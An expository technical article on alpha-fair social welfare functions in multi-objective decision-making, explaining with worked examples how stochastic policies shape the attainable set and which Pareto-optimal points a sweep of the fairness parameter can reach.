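# Which Pareto-optimal policies a one-parameter welfare family can reach

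## Policies, group utilities and the alpha-fair family

A social welfare function combines the utilities of several parties into one number, which can be used to rank options. Alpha-fair welfare is a family of such functions with one parameter, alpha. At alpha = 0, the best option is the one with the largest total utility. Higher values give more priority to parties that have little, and in the limit only the worst-off party counts. *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control* (Mo and Walrand, 2000) introduced the family in network engineering, as a standard for how computers should share a congested network. The family includes an existing standard, proportional fairness, and approaches max-min fairness, which concerns only the smallest share, as alpha grows. Researchers have since applied it to taxi dispatch, health care and the training of language models on the preferences of people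 who disagree.

A decision that affects several groups seldom has one right answer. Usually many policies are defensible in the minimal sense that no alternative would help one group without hurting another. Varying alpha selects some of these policies. Which policies can be selected this way, and how to reach the others, depend on geometry at least as much as on ethics.

### What a policy gives to each group

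A policy is a rule for acting. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that most of the literature here comes from, a policy assigns to every situation an action, or a probability for each available action. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) give the example of a health organisation with a limited budget for contacting the people in its programme. The policy determines whom staff contact at each step, based on how engaged each person currently is. One policy may serve older people best, while another may be best for people with low incomes. A language model is also a policy, because it assigns probabilities to the possible responses to a prompt.

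Suppose a policy affects n groups. Group i's expected utility, u_i, is an average over chance events and the group's members. The list u = (u_1, …, u_n) is the policy's group utility vector. For example, in *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Cousins, Asadi and colleagues, 2024), each entry is the expected total reward for one group of beneficiaries, with later rewards discounted. Because u_i is an average, it doesn't reflect inequality within the group. *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) accounts for this inequality by applying the alpha-fair formula within each group and then across groups.

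The attainable set is the set of all group utility vectors that the allowed policies produce. A budget, a law or a ban on choosing between policies at random can rule policies out.

One policy dominates another if it gives every group at least as much and some group strictly more. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no allowed policy dominates it. It is weakly Pareto-optimal, a weaker condition, if no allowed policy makes every group strictly better off. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with five actions whose values on two objectives are (0.1, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2), (0.3, 0.5), (0.8, 0.7) and (0.1, 0.2). Only the fourth is Pareto-optimal. The second is weakly Pareto-optimal because no action exceeds its 0.8 on the first objective, but the fourth is clearly better, since it matches that 0.8 and scores 0.5 more on the second objective.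 Such cases arise only from ties, and they will matter at the far end of alpha's range.

### The formula and its special cases

For positive utilities, alpha-fair welfare is

W_alpha(u) = Σ_i u_i^(1−alpha) / (1−alpha), for alpha ≥ 0 and alpha ≠ 1,

W_1(u) = Σ_i log u_i.

Positivity is a real condition. From alpha = 1 upwards, a group with utility zero sends the sum to minus infinity.

Alpha can be read as an exchange rate. In *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, Chen and Hooker (2020) compare a worse-off party i with a better-off party j. If i gains a small amount of utility, welfare stays constant when j loses (u_j/u_i)^alpha times that amount. If j has four times the utility of i, this loss equals i's gain at alpha = 0, is four times the gain at alpha = 1, and is sixteen times the gain at alpha = 2. For any alpha above 0, a transfer of utility from a better-off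 party to a worse-off one therefore raises welfare, provided it does not reverse their positions.

Much of the literature works with a different formula, the generalised mean (also "power mean" or "p-mean"):

M_p(u) = ( (1/n) Σ_i u_i^p )^(1/p), for p ≤ 1 and p ≠ 0,

with the geometric mean (u_1 × … × u_n)^(1/n) at p = 0. Put p = 1 − alpha, and the alpha-fair sum becomes

W_alpha(u) = (n/p) × M_p(u)^p.

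The right-hand side increases with M_p because its derivative, n × M_p^(p−1), is positive whether p is positive or negative. At alpha = 1 the identity becomes W_1 = n log M_0, which also increases with the mean. The alpha-fair sum and the mean M_p therefore rank all group utility vectors in the same order and have the same maximisers. Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026), in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, call them "ordinally equivalent" and prefer the mean because it is in units of utility. If every group has utility 5, the mean is 5, whereas the value of the alpha-fair sum depends on alpha and n.

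| alpha | p | What the best policy maximises | Usual names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | the total (equivalently, the arithmetic mean) | utilitarian |
| 1 | 0 | the product (equivalently, the geometric mean) | Nash welfare, proportional fairness |
| → infinity | → −infinity | the smallest utility | maximin, egalitarian, Rawlsian |

The last row refers to the mean, M_p, because the sum has no useful limit. For alpha above 1, M_p lies between the smallest utility and n^(1/(alpha−1)) times the smallest utility. With two groups and alpha = 11, this factor is 2^(1/10), so the mean is at most about 7% above the smallest utility.

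Notation varies between papers. Kim and colleagues use p for the welfare parameter and alpha for an approximation factor. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, use gamma for the parameter we call alpha. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, put the 1/n outside the root. For any fixed p other than 0, this only rescales welfare, so the best policy stays the same, but the printed formula no longer tends to the geometric mean as p goes to 0.

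One reason to use this family is a known result, cited by Kim and colleagues, that the generalised means are the only welfare functions that satisfy a set of standard axioms, including monotonicity, symmetry between parties and independence of scale. The axioms determine the form of the formula but not the value of alpha. Chen and Hooker object that alpha has no apparent meaning outside the formula, which makes it hard to defend one value for a given application. *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems* (2024) describes the usual practice, which is to solve the problem for several values, compute fairness indices for each solution and check whether any of the trade-offs is acceptable. A sweep solves for the best policy at each alpha from 0 upwards, with all groups weighted equally.

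A sweep over finite values of alpha never selects a dominated policy. If one policy dominates another, the dominating policy's terms in the welfare sum are all at least as large and at least one is larger, so the dominated policy cannot have the highest welfare. This argument requires welfare to rise strictly whenever any single group gains, which is not true of the minimum. Every finite alpha selects (2, 5) over (2, 2), but maximin ranks them equally, so a planner who maximises the minimum may choose a policy that is only weakly Pareto-optimal. The usual fix for maximin is to break ties by the second-smallest utility, then the third, and so on.

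### Two things called "the frontier"

The group frontier is the set of Pareto-optimal vectors in a space with one axis per group. If the attainable set is a solid region, the frontier is part of its outer surface and in general has n − 1 dimensions for n groups, so it is a curve for two groups, a surface for three, and seven-dimensional for eight. Fan and colleagues warn that the frontier's size may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Kim and colleagues add that even a decision-maker who had the whole frontier would have no guidance on which point to choose.

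The efficiency-fairness curve lies in only two dimensions, however many groups there are. It consists of the best attainable pairs of total utility and a fairness score, such as the minimum utility or Jain's index. *Access Management in Joint Sensing and Communication Systems* (2021) takes this view, reporting for each alpha the percentage of total utility lost relative to the most efficient allocation and the shortfall in the minimum relative to the max-min allocation. *On the Aloha throughput-fairness tradeoff* (2016) works out such curves for transmitters that share a radio channel.

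Park and colleagues took 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi and simulated a system that asks each person k questions before guessing the rest of their tastes, with a penalty for every question. They plotted mean utility against the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. Asking four questions gave the highest mean but considerable inequality, while asking ten gave near-perfect equality but a lower mean. Each choice of k is one point on the plot, which summarizes 5,000 separate utilities.

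*APPA* (2026), on aligning language models with the opinions of many groups, includes both kinds of chart. One has a separate axis for each of eight countries. Another plots every model by a fairness index and the score of its worst-served group. This also compresses the groups' scores into two numbers, although the second is the lowest score rather than the total.

Reducing group utilities to their total and minimum loses information. The vectors (6, 2) and (2, 6) share a point on the efficiency-fairness plane because they have the same total and the same minimum, but they give the larger share to different groups. A sweep that covers the whole efficiency-fairness curve may therefore miss much of the group frontier. With two groups, the frontier is a curve, and varying a single parameter might trace all of it, but with three or more groups there is a surface to cover, and a single parameter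 generally traces only a curve on it.

### Averaging before or after applying welfare

When outcomes are uncertain, welfare can be computed either after or before averaging over outcomes. Let G be the vector of group utilities in one outcome, so that u = E[G]. The welfare of averages, W(E[G]), is the welfare function applied to the expected utilities. The average of welfare, E[W(G)], is the expected value of the welfare computed in each outcome. Papers on reinforcement learning call these scalarised expected returns (SER) and expected scalarised returns (ESR), respectively.

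At alpha = 0 the average of welfare equals the welfare of averages, because a linear function commutes with the expectation, as *AETDICE* (2026) notes. For alpha above 0 the welfare function is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the average of welfare cannot exceed the welfare of averages. Fan and colleagues compare a policy that yields (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability and a policy that always yields slightly less than (0.5, 0.5). If welfare is the geometric mean, the first policy has a welfare of averages of 0.5, slightly higher than the second, but its average of welfare is zero because one of the two utilities is zero in every outcome.

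Researchers disagree about which criterion is right. Fan and colleagues choose the average of welfare, to avoid calling a policy fair when it is unfair in every episode. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) likewise counts fairness among the preferences over complete outcomes for which this order of averaging matters. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues instead that only the welfare of expected returns can properly guarantee fair treatment. That seems too strong. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) ties the welfare of averages to cases where people draw their utility from many runs of the same policy, and Kim and colleagues make the same distinction. If the lottery between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is run daily for the same two people, they share about equally. If it is run only once, one of them gets nothing,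 despite the even odds.

The lottery's group utility vector, (0.5, 0.5), dominates that of the safe policy, yet the average of welfare favours the safe policy. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives a starker example, in which the rejected policy has one and a half times the expected return of the chosen one on both objectives. So a sweep that maximises the welfare of averages never selects a dominated policy, but one that maximises the average of welfare can. The welfare of averages is the natural criterion for questions about the group frontier, and the *Practical Guide* reports that it is also the more common one in multi-objective reinforcement learning. It can also be far easier to compute. Fan and colleagues prove that, under the usual assumption that P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best average Nash welfare in general,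 even in deterministic environments, whereas efficient methods exist for the Nash welfare of averages.

The alpha-fair sum and the generalised mean have the same maximisers only when utilities are averaged before either formula is applied. Take two groups, and compare an even chance of (1, 1) or (9, 9) with a certain (4.5, 4.5). The average of the geometric mean is 5 for the gamble and 4.5 for the certainty, so this criterion prefers the gamble. The average of the sum of logarithms is about 2.2 for the gamble and 3.0 for the certainty, so this one prefers the certainty. Kim and colleagues use the expectation of the generalised mean, while Park and colleagues use the expectation of the sum of powers, so their optimal policies may differ even at the same parameter value.

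### Four policies for two groups

A small invented example will serve from here on. A planner has four policies and two groups, and the utilities are expected values.

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 |
| D | 7 | 1.8 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 10 |

The table lists the policies from best to worst for group 1. Group 1's utility falls at every step (10, 7, 4, 1) while group 2's rises (1, 1.8, 4, 10), so switching from one policy to another always makes one group worse off. All four policies are therefore Pareto-optimal, provided the planner must commit to one of them and may not choose between them at random.

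## Finding the shape of what the policies can produce

If the planner may choose between policies at random, C and D are no longer Pareto-optimal. So the planner has to decide which policies are allowed before computing anything, because that choice determines the shape of the attainable set.

The standard model is a Markov decision process. At each step, the process is in one of a finite number of states, the policy picks an action, and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) sorts policies by what they may depend on. A deterministic stationary policy always takes the same action in a given state. A stochastic stationary policy draws a new action at each visit to a state, using fixed probabilities for that state. A history-dependent policy may also use everything that happened earlier.

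### Deterministic policies give separate points

A process with 8 states and 7 actions has 7^8, or about 5.8 million, deterministic stationary policies. Each policy produces one group utility vector, so the attainable set is a finite set of separate points.

The usual way to search such a set is to give group 1 a weight w between 0 and 1, give group 2 the weight 1 − w, and maximise the weighted sum of utilities. For the four policies of the example, the sums are:

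| w | A (10, 1) | D (7, 1.8) | C (4, 4) | B (1, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 4 | **9.1** |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 4 | **7.3** |
| 0.5 | **5.5** | 4.4 | 4 | **5.5** |
| 0.7 | **7.3** | 5.4 | 4 | 3.7 |
| 0.9 | **9.1** | 6.5 | 4 | 1.9 |

A finer grid would still not select C or D. A scores 1 + 9w and B scores 10 − 9w, so the higher of the two scores is always at least 5.5, while C always scores 4. D beats A only when w is below about 0.21 and beats B only when w is above about 0.58, so it never beats both at the same w. In a plot of the two utilities, A and B lie on the line u1 + u2 = 11, and C and D lie below it.

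A supported point is a Pareto-optimal vector that maximises some weighted sum of group utilities with non-negative weights. A and B are supported, but C and D are not. Qiu and colleagues prove more generally that when only deterministic policies are allowed, strictly positive weights never select a dominated policy but may miss some Pareto-optimal ones.

The missed policies can be ones that people want. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* describes a mining company with three possible sites. Two of them hold one mineral each, and the third holds both but in smaller amounts. The owner may prefer the third site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests, even though no prices for the minerals would make it the most valuable. An owner with this preference is implicitly using a nonlinear function of the two quantities. Alpha-fair welfare is nonlinear for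 every alpha above 0, so it can also select unsupported points. The next section covers which points a sweep over alpha reaches.

Even without randomness, which policies are Pareto-optimal can depend on whether a policy may keep track of time. The same survey adapts an example by White (1982) with a single state and three actions, which give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) at every step. If the planner has to repeat one action forever, all three choices are Pareto-optimal. But a deterministic policy that alternates between the first two actions yields about (15.8, 14.2) with a discount factor of 0.9, while repeating the third action yields (10, 10). Alternating dominates the third action whenever the discount factor is above 0.5.

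### Stochastic policies give a polytope

Qiu and colleagues credit Lu, Herman and Yu (2022) with the proof that stochastic policies make the attainable set convex, meaning it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Qiu and colleagues prove further that the set is a convex polytope, a bounded region with flat sides and finitely many corners (a polygon for two groups). Grand-Clément sets out the ingredients of the argument in the case of discounted rewards.

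It starts from how often a policy takes each action in each state. Let γ be the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less, and define

μ(s, a) = Σ_t γ^t × Pr(the process is in state s and the policy takes action a at step t).

If group i receives an expected reward r_i(s, a) each time the policy takes action a in state s, then its expected utility is

u_i = Σ_{s,a} μ(s, a) × r_i(s, a).

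The second formula adds up the same rewards by state-action pair rather than by time step. It multiplies the discounted count of visits to each pair by the pair's reward, then sums the results. Expected utility is therefore linear in the frequencies μ.

The frequencies have to be consistent with each other, because a policy can act in a state only after the process has arrived there. For every state s′,

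Σ_a μ(s′, a) = p0(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) × μ(s, a),

where p0(s′) is the probability of starting in s′ and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving there from s after action a. The left side is the discounted time that the process spends in s′, and the right side is the inflow. There is one such equation per state, all of them are linear, and the only other requirement is that no frequency is negative. Summing the equations over all states shows that the frequencies add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the region is bounded. A bounded region that finitely many linear equations and inequalities define is a polytope.

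Every point in this region corresponds to some policy. One such policy takes each action in a state with probability equal to that action's share of the state's total frequency. The corners correspond to deterministic policies. By a standard result in linear programming, the number of positive frequencies at a corner cannot exceed the number of states the policy visits. Each visited state needs at least one, so it has exactly one, and the policy always takes the same action there.

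The last step is to map frequencies to utilities. The group utility vector is a linear function of μ. A linear function maps a polytope to another polytope, and each corner of the new polytope comes from a corner of the original. So the attainable set is a polytope, and each of its corners is the group utility vector of a deterministic policy. A deterministic policy's vector can also lie on an edge or in the interior, as those of C and D do once random choice is allowed.

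Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, prove the same for long-run averages, where the frequencies are shares of time. They assume that every stationary policy eventually settles into a single recurring set of states, so the starting state doesn't affect the long-run average.

### Memory and step-by-step randomness

The derivation also shows that memory does not enlarge the attainable set once policies can be stochastic. The frequencies of a history-dependent policy satisfy the same equations, so some stationary stochastic policy has the same frequencies and gives every group the same expected utility.

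This is consistent with a case in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* in which memory can help. A process reaches a state with accumulated rewards of either (5, 0) or (3, 3), and the policy then chooses between a final (4, 4) and a final (0, 5). The planner cares about the smaller total. A policy with memory picks (0, 5) after the first history and (4, 4) after the second, for totals of (5, 5) or (7, 7). If the two histories are equally likely, its expected utilities are (6, 6). A policy without memory that chooses by a fair coin toss has the same expected utilities. Memory has an advantage only if the planner applies the minimum to each outcome separately and then averages, which gives 6 for the policy with memory and 4.75 for the one without.

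Averaging the action probabilities of two policies can give lower expected utilities than averaging their frequencies. Suppose that A and B each take two steps. A goes left both times, B goes right both times, and changing direction earns nothing. Averaging their action probabilities means tossing a coin at each step, so the directions don't match half of the time and the expected utilities are (2.75, 2.75). Averaging their frequencies gives (5.5, 5.5), and the recovery rule above turns the averaged frequencies into a policy that tosses a coin at the first step and then keeps going the same way.

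Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, prove a general version. If two deterministic policies differ in a single state, the expected utilities trace a straight line as the action probabilities shift gradually from one policy to the other. If the policies differ in several states, then in almost all decision processes the path is not straight.

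### What linear weights reach, and the ties they leave

Qiu and colleagues prove that, when policies can be stochastic, a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if it maximises a weighted sum for some strictly positive weights. If some weights may be zero, the policies that maximise such a sum are exactly the weakly Pareto-optimal ones.

A policy that maximizes a weighted sum with positive weights on every group must be Pareto-optimal, because a dominating policy would have a larger weighted sum. The converse holds because the polytope has flat sides and no curved boundary. Convexity alone would not be enough. For example, in the quarter disc of non-negative vectors with u1² + u2² ≤ 1, the point (1, 0) is Pareto-optimal, but it maximizes a weighted sum only when group 2 has zero weight. With any positive weight on group 2, a small move along the arc gains more than it loses.

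Linear weights still have a defect, which Qiu and colleagues illustrate with a two-armed bandit, a decision process with one state and two actions. The actions are worth (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2) to the two groups, and stochastic policies fill the segment between these points. Every point on the segment is Pareto-optimal. If group 1's weight is below one half, the first action is best, and if it is above one half, the second is. At exactly one half, all policies tie. Linear weights therefore cannot single out (0.5, 0.5), because the only weights that make it optimal also make every other point on the segment optimal.

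Qiu and colleagues' theorem suggests that this difficulty is the normal case, although they present it as one that arises in certain situations. The frontier of a polytope consists of flat pieces. If it has more than one corner, any positive weights that select a Pareto-optimal vector other than a corner also select every other point on a whole edge or face. Using a finer grid of weights doesn't help. In the running example with random choice allowed, a hundred evenly spaced weights would return A or B at every value except one half, where the answer depends on how the solver breaks ties. Linear weights are therefore useful for finding corners but not for choosing a compromise between them. Tchebycheff scalarization, to which a later section returns, can single out each point on a flat face.

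### Mixing A and B

A mixture policy draws one of several policies at random and then follows it. If the planner draws A with probability q and B otherwise, the expected utilities are

(10q + 1 − q, q + 10 − 10q) = (1 + 9q, 10 − 9q).

At q = 1/2 each group expects 5.5, more than the 4 it gets under C. At q = 3/4 the groups expect 7.75 and 3.25, which beats D for both. The single mixture at q = 2/3 dominates both policies, since it yields (7, 4), compared with (4, 4) for C and (7, 1.8) for D. The group frontier is now the segment from A to B.

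Mixing also explains why the linear weights skipped C and D. For any weights, the score of (7, 4) is an average of the scores of A and B, so A or B scores at least as high as (7, 4). If both weights are positive, (7, 4) scores higher than either C or D.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* concludes from this that, when random choice is allowed, a planner needs only a set of deterministic policies that contains a best one for every choice of linear weights, because mixing those policies produces the rest of the frontier. The full list of undominated deterministic policies is necessary only if random choice is ruled out, preferences may be nonlinear and the planner wants a range of policies to choose from.

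However, not every mixture is Pareto-optimal. According to the survey, the planner should mix only neighbouring policies on the frontier. If the example had a fifth policy with utilities (7, 7), an even mixture of A and B would give (5.5, 5.5), which is worse for both groups. The sensible mixtures would combine the fifth policy with A or with B.

Whether C is worth keeping depends on whether the planner averages before or after calculating welfare. If the planner maximises the average of welfare, with the geometric mean as the welfare function, every mixture of A and B scores √10, or about 3.2, and C scores 4. C is then still the best of the four, even though a mixture dominates it in expectation.

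Some planners cannot randomise. The survey's example is clinical treatment, where tossing a coin to decide a patient's care may be inappropriate. Grand-Clément adds that a random policy delegates part of the decision to a random number generator, which may be hard to explain to practitioners. In such settings C and D return to the frontier, and the planner needs a method that can find unsupported points. For Tchebycheff scalarization, Qiu and colleagues leave open how to design an efficient learning algorithm for deterministic policies, because their own algorithms rely on mixtures.

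### How much randomness a policy needs

Policies often need little randomness. Luo and Pappas show that a policy can reach any point on an edge of the polytope of frequencies by randomising in a single state and acting deterministically everywhere else. The two policies at the ends of the edge differ only in that state.

Luo and Pappas also give the required probability in closed form. Suppose the planner wants frequencies halfway between those of two such policies. The first policy spends 40% of its time in the state where they differ, and the second spends 10%. The new policy should then take the first one's action with probability 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8 at each visit. This probability is above one half because the planner sets a probability per visit while aiming at a share of time, and the first policy spends more time in that state.

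Randomising at each visit to a state is like running the earlier lottery every day, while drawing once between two policies is like running it only once. Under Luo and Pappas's assumptions, a stationary policy that randomises in one state keeps returning to that state, and over a long run each group's average reward settles near its expected value. Both procedures give the same group utility vector, so they correspond to the same point in the attainable set.

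For points inside a higher-dimensional face, the policy may have to randomise in up to n states, where n is the number of groups. Luo and Pappas prove that if welfare rises strictly whenever any group gains, the best policy is equivalent to a mixture of at most n Pareto-optimal deterministic policies. The proof uses Carathéodory's theorem, by which any point of a d-dimensional polytope is a weighted average of at most d + 1 of its corners. A face on the boundary has at most n − 1 dimensions, so n corners suffice. Alpha-fair welfare meets the condition at every finite alpha, so with two groups the planner never has to mix more than two policies.

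An expected budget, such as a limit on the average number of phone calls per week, adds one more linear condition on the frequencies. This cuts the polytope down to a smaller one, whose new corners may belong to policies that randomise. The attainable set still has flat sides, but its corners are no longer guaranteed to come from deterministic policies.

### Computing the whole frontier

For small problems, one can compute the exact frontier without using weights. Li and colleagues do this for discounted rewards, assuming that the transition probabilities are known and that the process may start in any state. Their key result is that deterministic policies at neighbouring corners differ in only one state, except in a measure-zero set of decision processes.

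The algorithm starts with arbitrary positive weights and solves one ordinary decision problem to find a corner of the frontier. It then evaluates the corner's neighbours, which are the deterministic policies that differ from it in a single state, and discards any that another neighbour dominates. It builds the convex hull of the current corner and the remaining neighbours, keeps the faces that belong to the frontier, and adds their other corners to a queue. It repeats these steps for each corner in the queue until none remain. In a process with 8 states and 7 actions, each corner has 48 neighbours, so the algorithm avoids comparing all 5.8 million deterministic policies with one another.

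Li and colleagues tested the algorithm on very small problems, with three objectives, 5 or 8 states, and 5 to 7 actions. It always recovered every face of the frontier, while a method that compares all deterministic policies soon became impractical because its running time grew so fast. The algorithm takes one iteration for each corner of the frontier, and the number of corners can become very large, so the result is more informative about the frontier's structure than about what is feasible in a large application.

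For two groups, we can draw the frontier by joining neighbouring corners with straight lines, but for three or more we also need to know which faces belong to it. In a three-objective example with only 4 states and 3 actions, Li and colleagues find a corner that belongs to the frontier although none of the two-dimensional faces around it do, so it connects to the rest of the frontier only by an edge. Their algorithm therefore checks each face separately. A face lies on the frontier if some non-negative combination of the outward directions of the flat sides that meet there is positive for every group.

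The edge between two adjacent Pareto-optimal corners does not always lie on the frontier, so edges need this check too. Luo and Pappas claim that the edge always does, but a problem with one state and three actions worth (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (1, 1, 1) is a counterexample. All three actions are Pareto-optimal, and any two are adjacent because there is only one state in which they could differ. Yet an even mixture of the first two yields (1, 1, 0), which the third dominates. The edge-by-edge test of Li and colleagues is therefore safer.

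In Luo and Pappas's application, a sensor decides when to use energy to send its estimate to a receiver. This problem has more structure because every corner of the frontier is a threshold policy, so they can trace the exact frontier without solving any decision problem.

### What randomness adds to welfare

In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) state that for a concave welfare function, some stochastic policy is at least as good as the best deterministic one. Their main case is generalised Gini welfare, which sorts the utilities from lowest to highest and gives the largest weight to the lowest.

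The inequality is nearly trivial. Deterministic policies are special cases of stochastic ones, so allowing stochastic policies cannot lower the maximum, whatever the welfare function. Concavity affects whether they can raise it. If welfare is concave, a mixture of two policies is worth at least the average of their values, and often more. If welfare were convex, some deterministic policy would always be among the best choices, and the planner could ignore mixtures.

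In the running example, with a Gini weight of 0.7 on the worse-off group and 0.3 on the other, the even mixture of A and B scores 5.5. The best single policy, C, scores 4, while A and B each score 3.7 and D scores about 3.4. Another of Siddique and colleagues' propositions is that, for such a welfare function, there is always an optimal policy that maximises some linear weighting. This is true if the set includes mixtures, but it can fail if the planner has to commit to one policy. In this example, only A and B would then maximise a linear weighting, and C scores higher than both.

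Siddique and colleagues also compared learning algorithms on three simulated tasks: managing populations of sea otters and abalone, collecting three kinds of resources on a grid, and choosing advertisements for seven products. One algorithm learned policies that take past rewards into account, and another learned policies that also randomize their choice of action. In the wildlife task, the randomized policies achieved higher welfare and a better result for the worse-off species. In the resource task, they again had the highest welfare, but their utilities were more unequal, apparently because they collected more overall. The results show that such policies can be learned in practice. However, they are averages over five training runs of approximate algorithms, so they don't establish how much of the difference comes from the larger attainable set and how much from the training method.

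## Predicting where a sweep of alpha lands

A sweep over finite values of alpha selects only Pareto-optimal policies, but it can miss most of them. If the planner in the running example may mix A and B, every point on the segment between them is Pareto-optimal, yet every alpha above 0 selects the same one, (5.5, 5.5). One can predict this from the shape of the frontier without solving a decision problem for each alpha. The prediction below requires positive utilities and a convex attainable set. Mixing guarantees the convexity.

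### The weights that an optimum implies

A normal vector at a frontier point u is a list of non-negative weights λ = (λ_1, …, λ_n), not all zero, such that no attainable vector has a larger weighted sum than u. The normal vector is unique up to scale where the frontier is smooth, but a corner has a range of them.

If group i's utility rises by a small amount, alpha-fair welfare rises by u_i^(−alpha) times that amount. The point u maximises welfare exactly when these rates form a normal vector at u, that is, when for some constant c > 0

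λ_i = c × u_i^(−alpha) for every group i.

The condition is necessary. If the rates are not a normal vector, some attainable v has a larger sum than u when both are weighted by the rates. The set is convex, so the planner can raise welfare by taking a small step from u towards v. The condition is also sufficient. Welfare is concave, so moving from u to v changes it by at most Σ_i u_i^(−alpha) × (v_i − u_i), which is never positive if the rates are a normal vector.

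Taking logarithms gives

log λ_i = log c − alpha × log u_i.

We can plot one dot per group, with log u_i on the horizontal axis and log λ_i on the vertical axis. The sweep reaches u if and only if the dots lie on a straight line of slope −alpha for some alpha of at least 0.

The numbers u_i^(−alpha) are the implied weights of the optimum u. The optimum also maximises the linear sum with these weights, although other points might tie with it. The ratio of group i's implied weight to group j's is (u_j/u_i)^alpha, the exchange rate that Chen and Hooker use to interpret alpha. At alpha = 1 it equals the ratio of the utilities, u_j/u_i. Rachmilevitch (2014), in *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian*, credits Brock (1979) with reading this equality as a kind of egalitarianism.

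The test can be checked against results in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Energy Resource Allocations* (Li, Motoki and Zhang, 2024), which studies a company that buys electricity for its users at a price that rises with the total purchase. Each user's surplus is the value of the electricity minus the payment. For two users, the test predicts that the frontier's slope at each optimum, meaning the surplus user 2 loses per unit user 1 gains, equals (u_2/u_1)^alpha. The first three columns below come from the paper, and the other two are calculated from them.

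| alpha | User 1 | User 2 | Predicted slope | Average slope to the next row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.281 | 3.375 | 1.00 | 1.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.527 | 3.003 | 2.39 | 3.11 |
| 1 | 0.668 | 2.564 | 3.84 | 4.53 |
| 2 | 0.822 | 1.867 | 5.16 | 5.74 |
| infinity | 0.977 | 0.977 | | |

On a frontier that bulges outwards, the average slope between two points must lie between the slopes at those points. The first three rows satisfy this, and the fourth average is above 5.16, as it should be.

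### Two groups

Two dots always lie on a straight line, so with two groups the only question is which way the line slopes. Solving the condition for alpha gives

alpha = log(λ_2/λ_1) / log(u_1/u_2).

The utilitarian point is the point with the largest total, or the most equal such point if several tie. If group 1 is better off there, the sweep covers exactly the arc of the frontier from that point to the maximin point.

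The sweep covers the whole arc because each alpha above 0 has only one optimum, and that optimum moves continuously as alpha changes. The optimum is unique because welfare is strictly concave. If there were two optima, the point halfway between them would be attainable and have higher welfare. To show continuity, suppose alpha approaches some value a > 0 while the optima approach a point v. Welfare is continuous in alpha and u together, so v must be the unique optimum for a.

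As alpha falls to 0, the optima approach a utilitarian point. If several utilitarian points tie, the optima approach the most equal of them, because any alpha above 0 favours a transfer from the better-off group to the worse-off one. At the upper end of the sweep, the generalised mean approaches the smallest utility, so the optima approach a maximin point. If the optimum moves continuously along the arc between these two points, it passes through every point in between.

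The formula for alpha excludes the rest of the frontier. Beyond the utilitarian point, group 1 has more than group 2, but each further unit for group 1 takes more than one unit from group 2. λ_1 therefore exceeds λ_2, and the formula gives a negative alpha. Beyond the maximin point, group 2 has more and λ_2 exceeds λ_1, so alpha is again negative. In some problems, group 1 has more than group 2 everywhere on the frontier, so the maximin point is the end of the frontier.

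For bargaining between two people, Rachmilevitch states the second half of this result, that every optimum in the family lies between the utilitarian and egalitarian points. The continuity argument shows that the sweep also reaches every point on the frontier between them. As alpha rises, the optimum moves only toward the maximin point. Along the arc from the utilitarian point to the maximin point, λ_2/λ_1 never falls and u_1/u_2 falls, so a higher alpha selects each successive point.

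An ellipse makes the arc easy to compute. Let the frontier be the part of u_1² + 4u_2² = 4 on which both utilities are positive. The normal vector at u is proportional to (u_1, 4u_2), so the condition becomes

u_1/(4u_2) = (u_1/u_2)^(−alpha), which gives u_1/u_2 = 4^(1/(1+alpha)).

| alpha | u_1/u_2 | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1.79 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 1.15 | 0.82 |
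| → infinity | → 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The sweep cannot reach points where group 1 has more than four times the utility of group 2, or less utility than group 2. For example, (1.90, 0.31) is Pareto-optimal, but reaching it would require an alpha of about −0.23. Group 1's utility ranges from 0 to 2 on the whole frontier and from 0.89 to 1.79 on the arc the sweep reaches, which is about 45% of the full range.

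Li, Motoki and Zhang observe the same restriction in the electricity problem and defend it. They describe some of the omitted points as neither efficient nor fair by their measures, and advise the company to look only between the utilitarian and max-min points. With two groups, this is a good argument if the groups have equal claims, because any point outside that arc has a smaller minimum than the nearer end of the arc and a total that is no larger. The argument fails if the planner has a reason to favour one group, such as a legal duty or a past injustice. Haake and Qin, in *On unification of solutions to the bargaining problem*, give axioms for a version of the family with two kinds of parameter, an elasticity that plays the role of alpha and a distribution parameter that can favour one party. A sweep of alpha varies only the elasticity and keeps the distribution parameter neutral.

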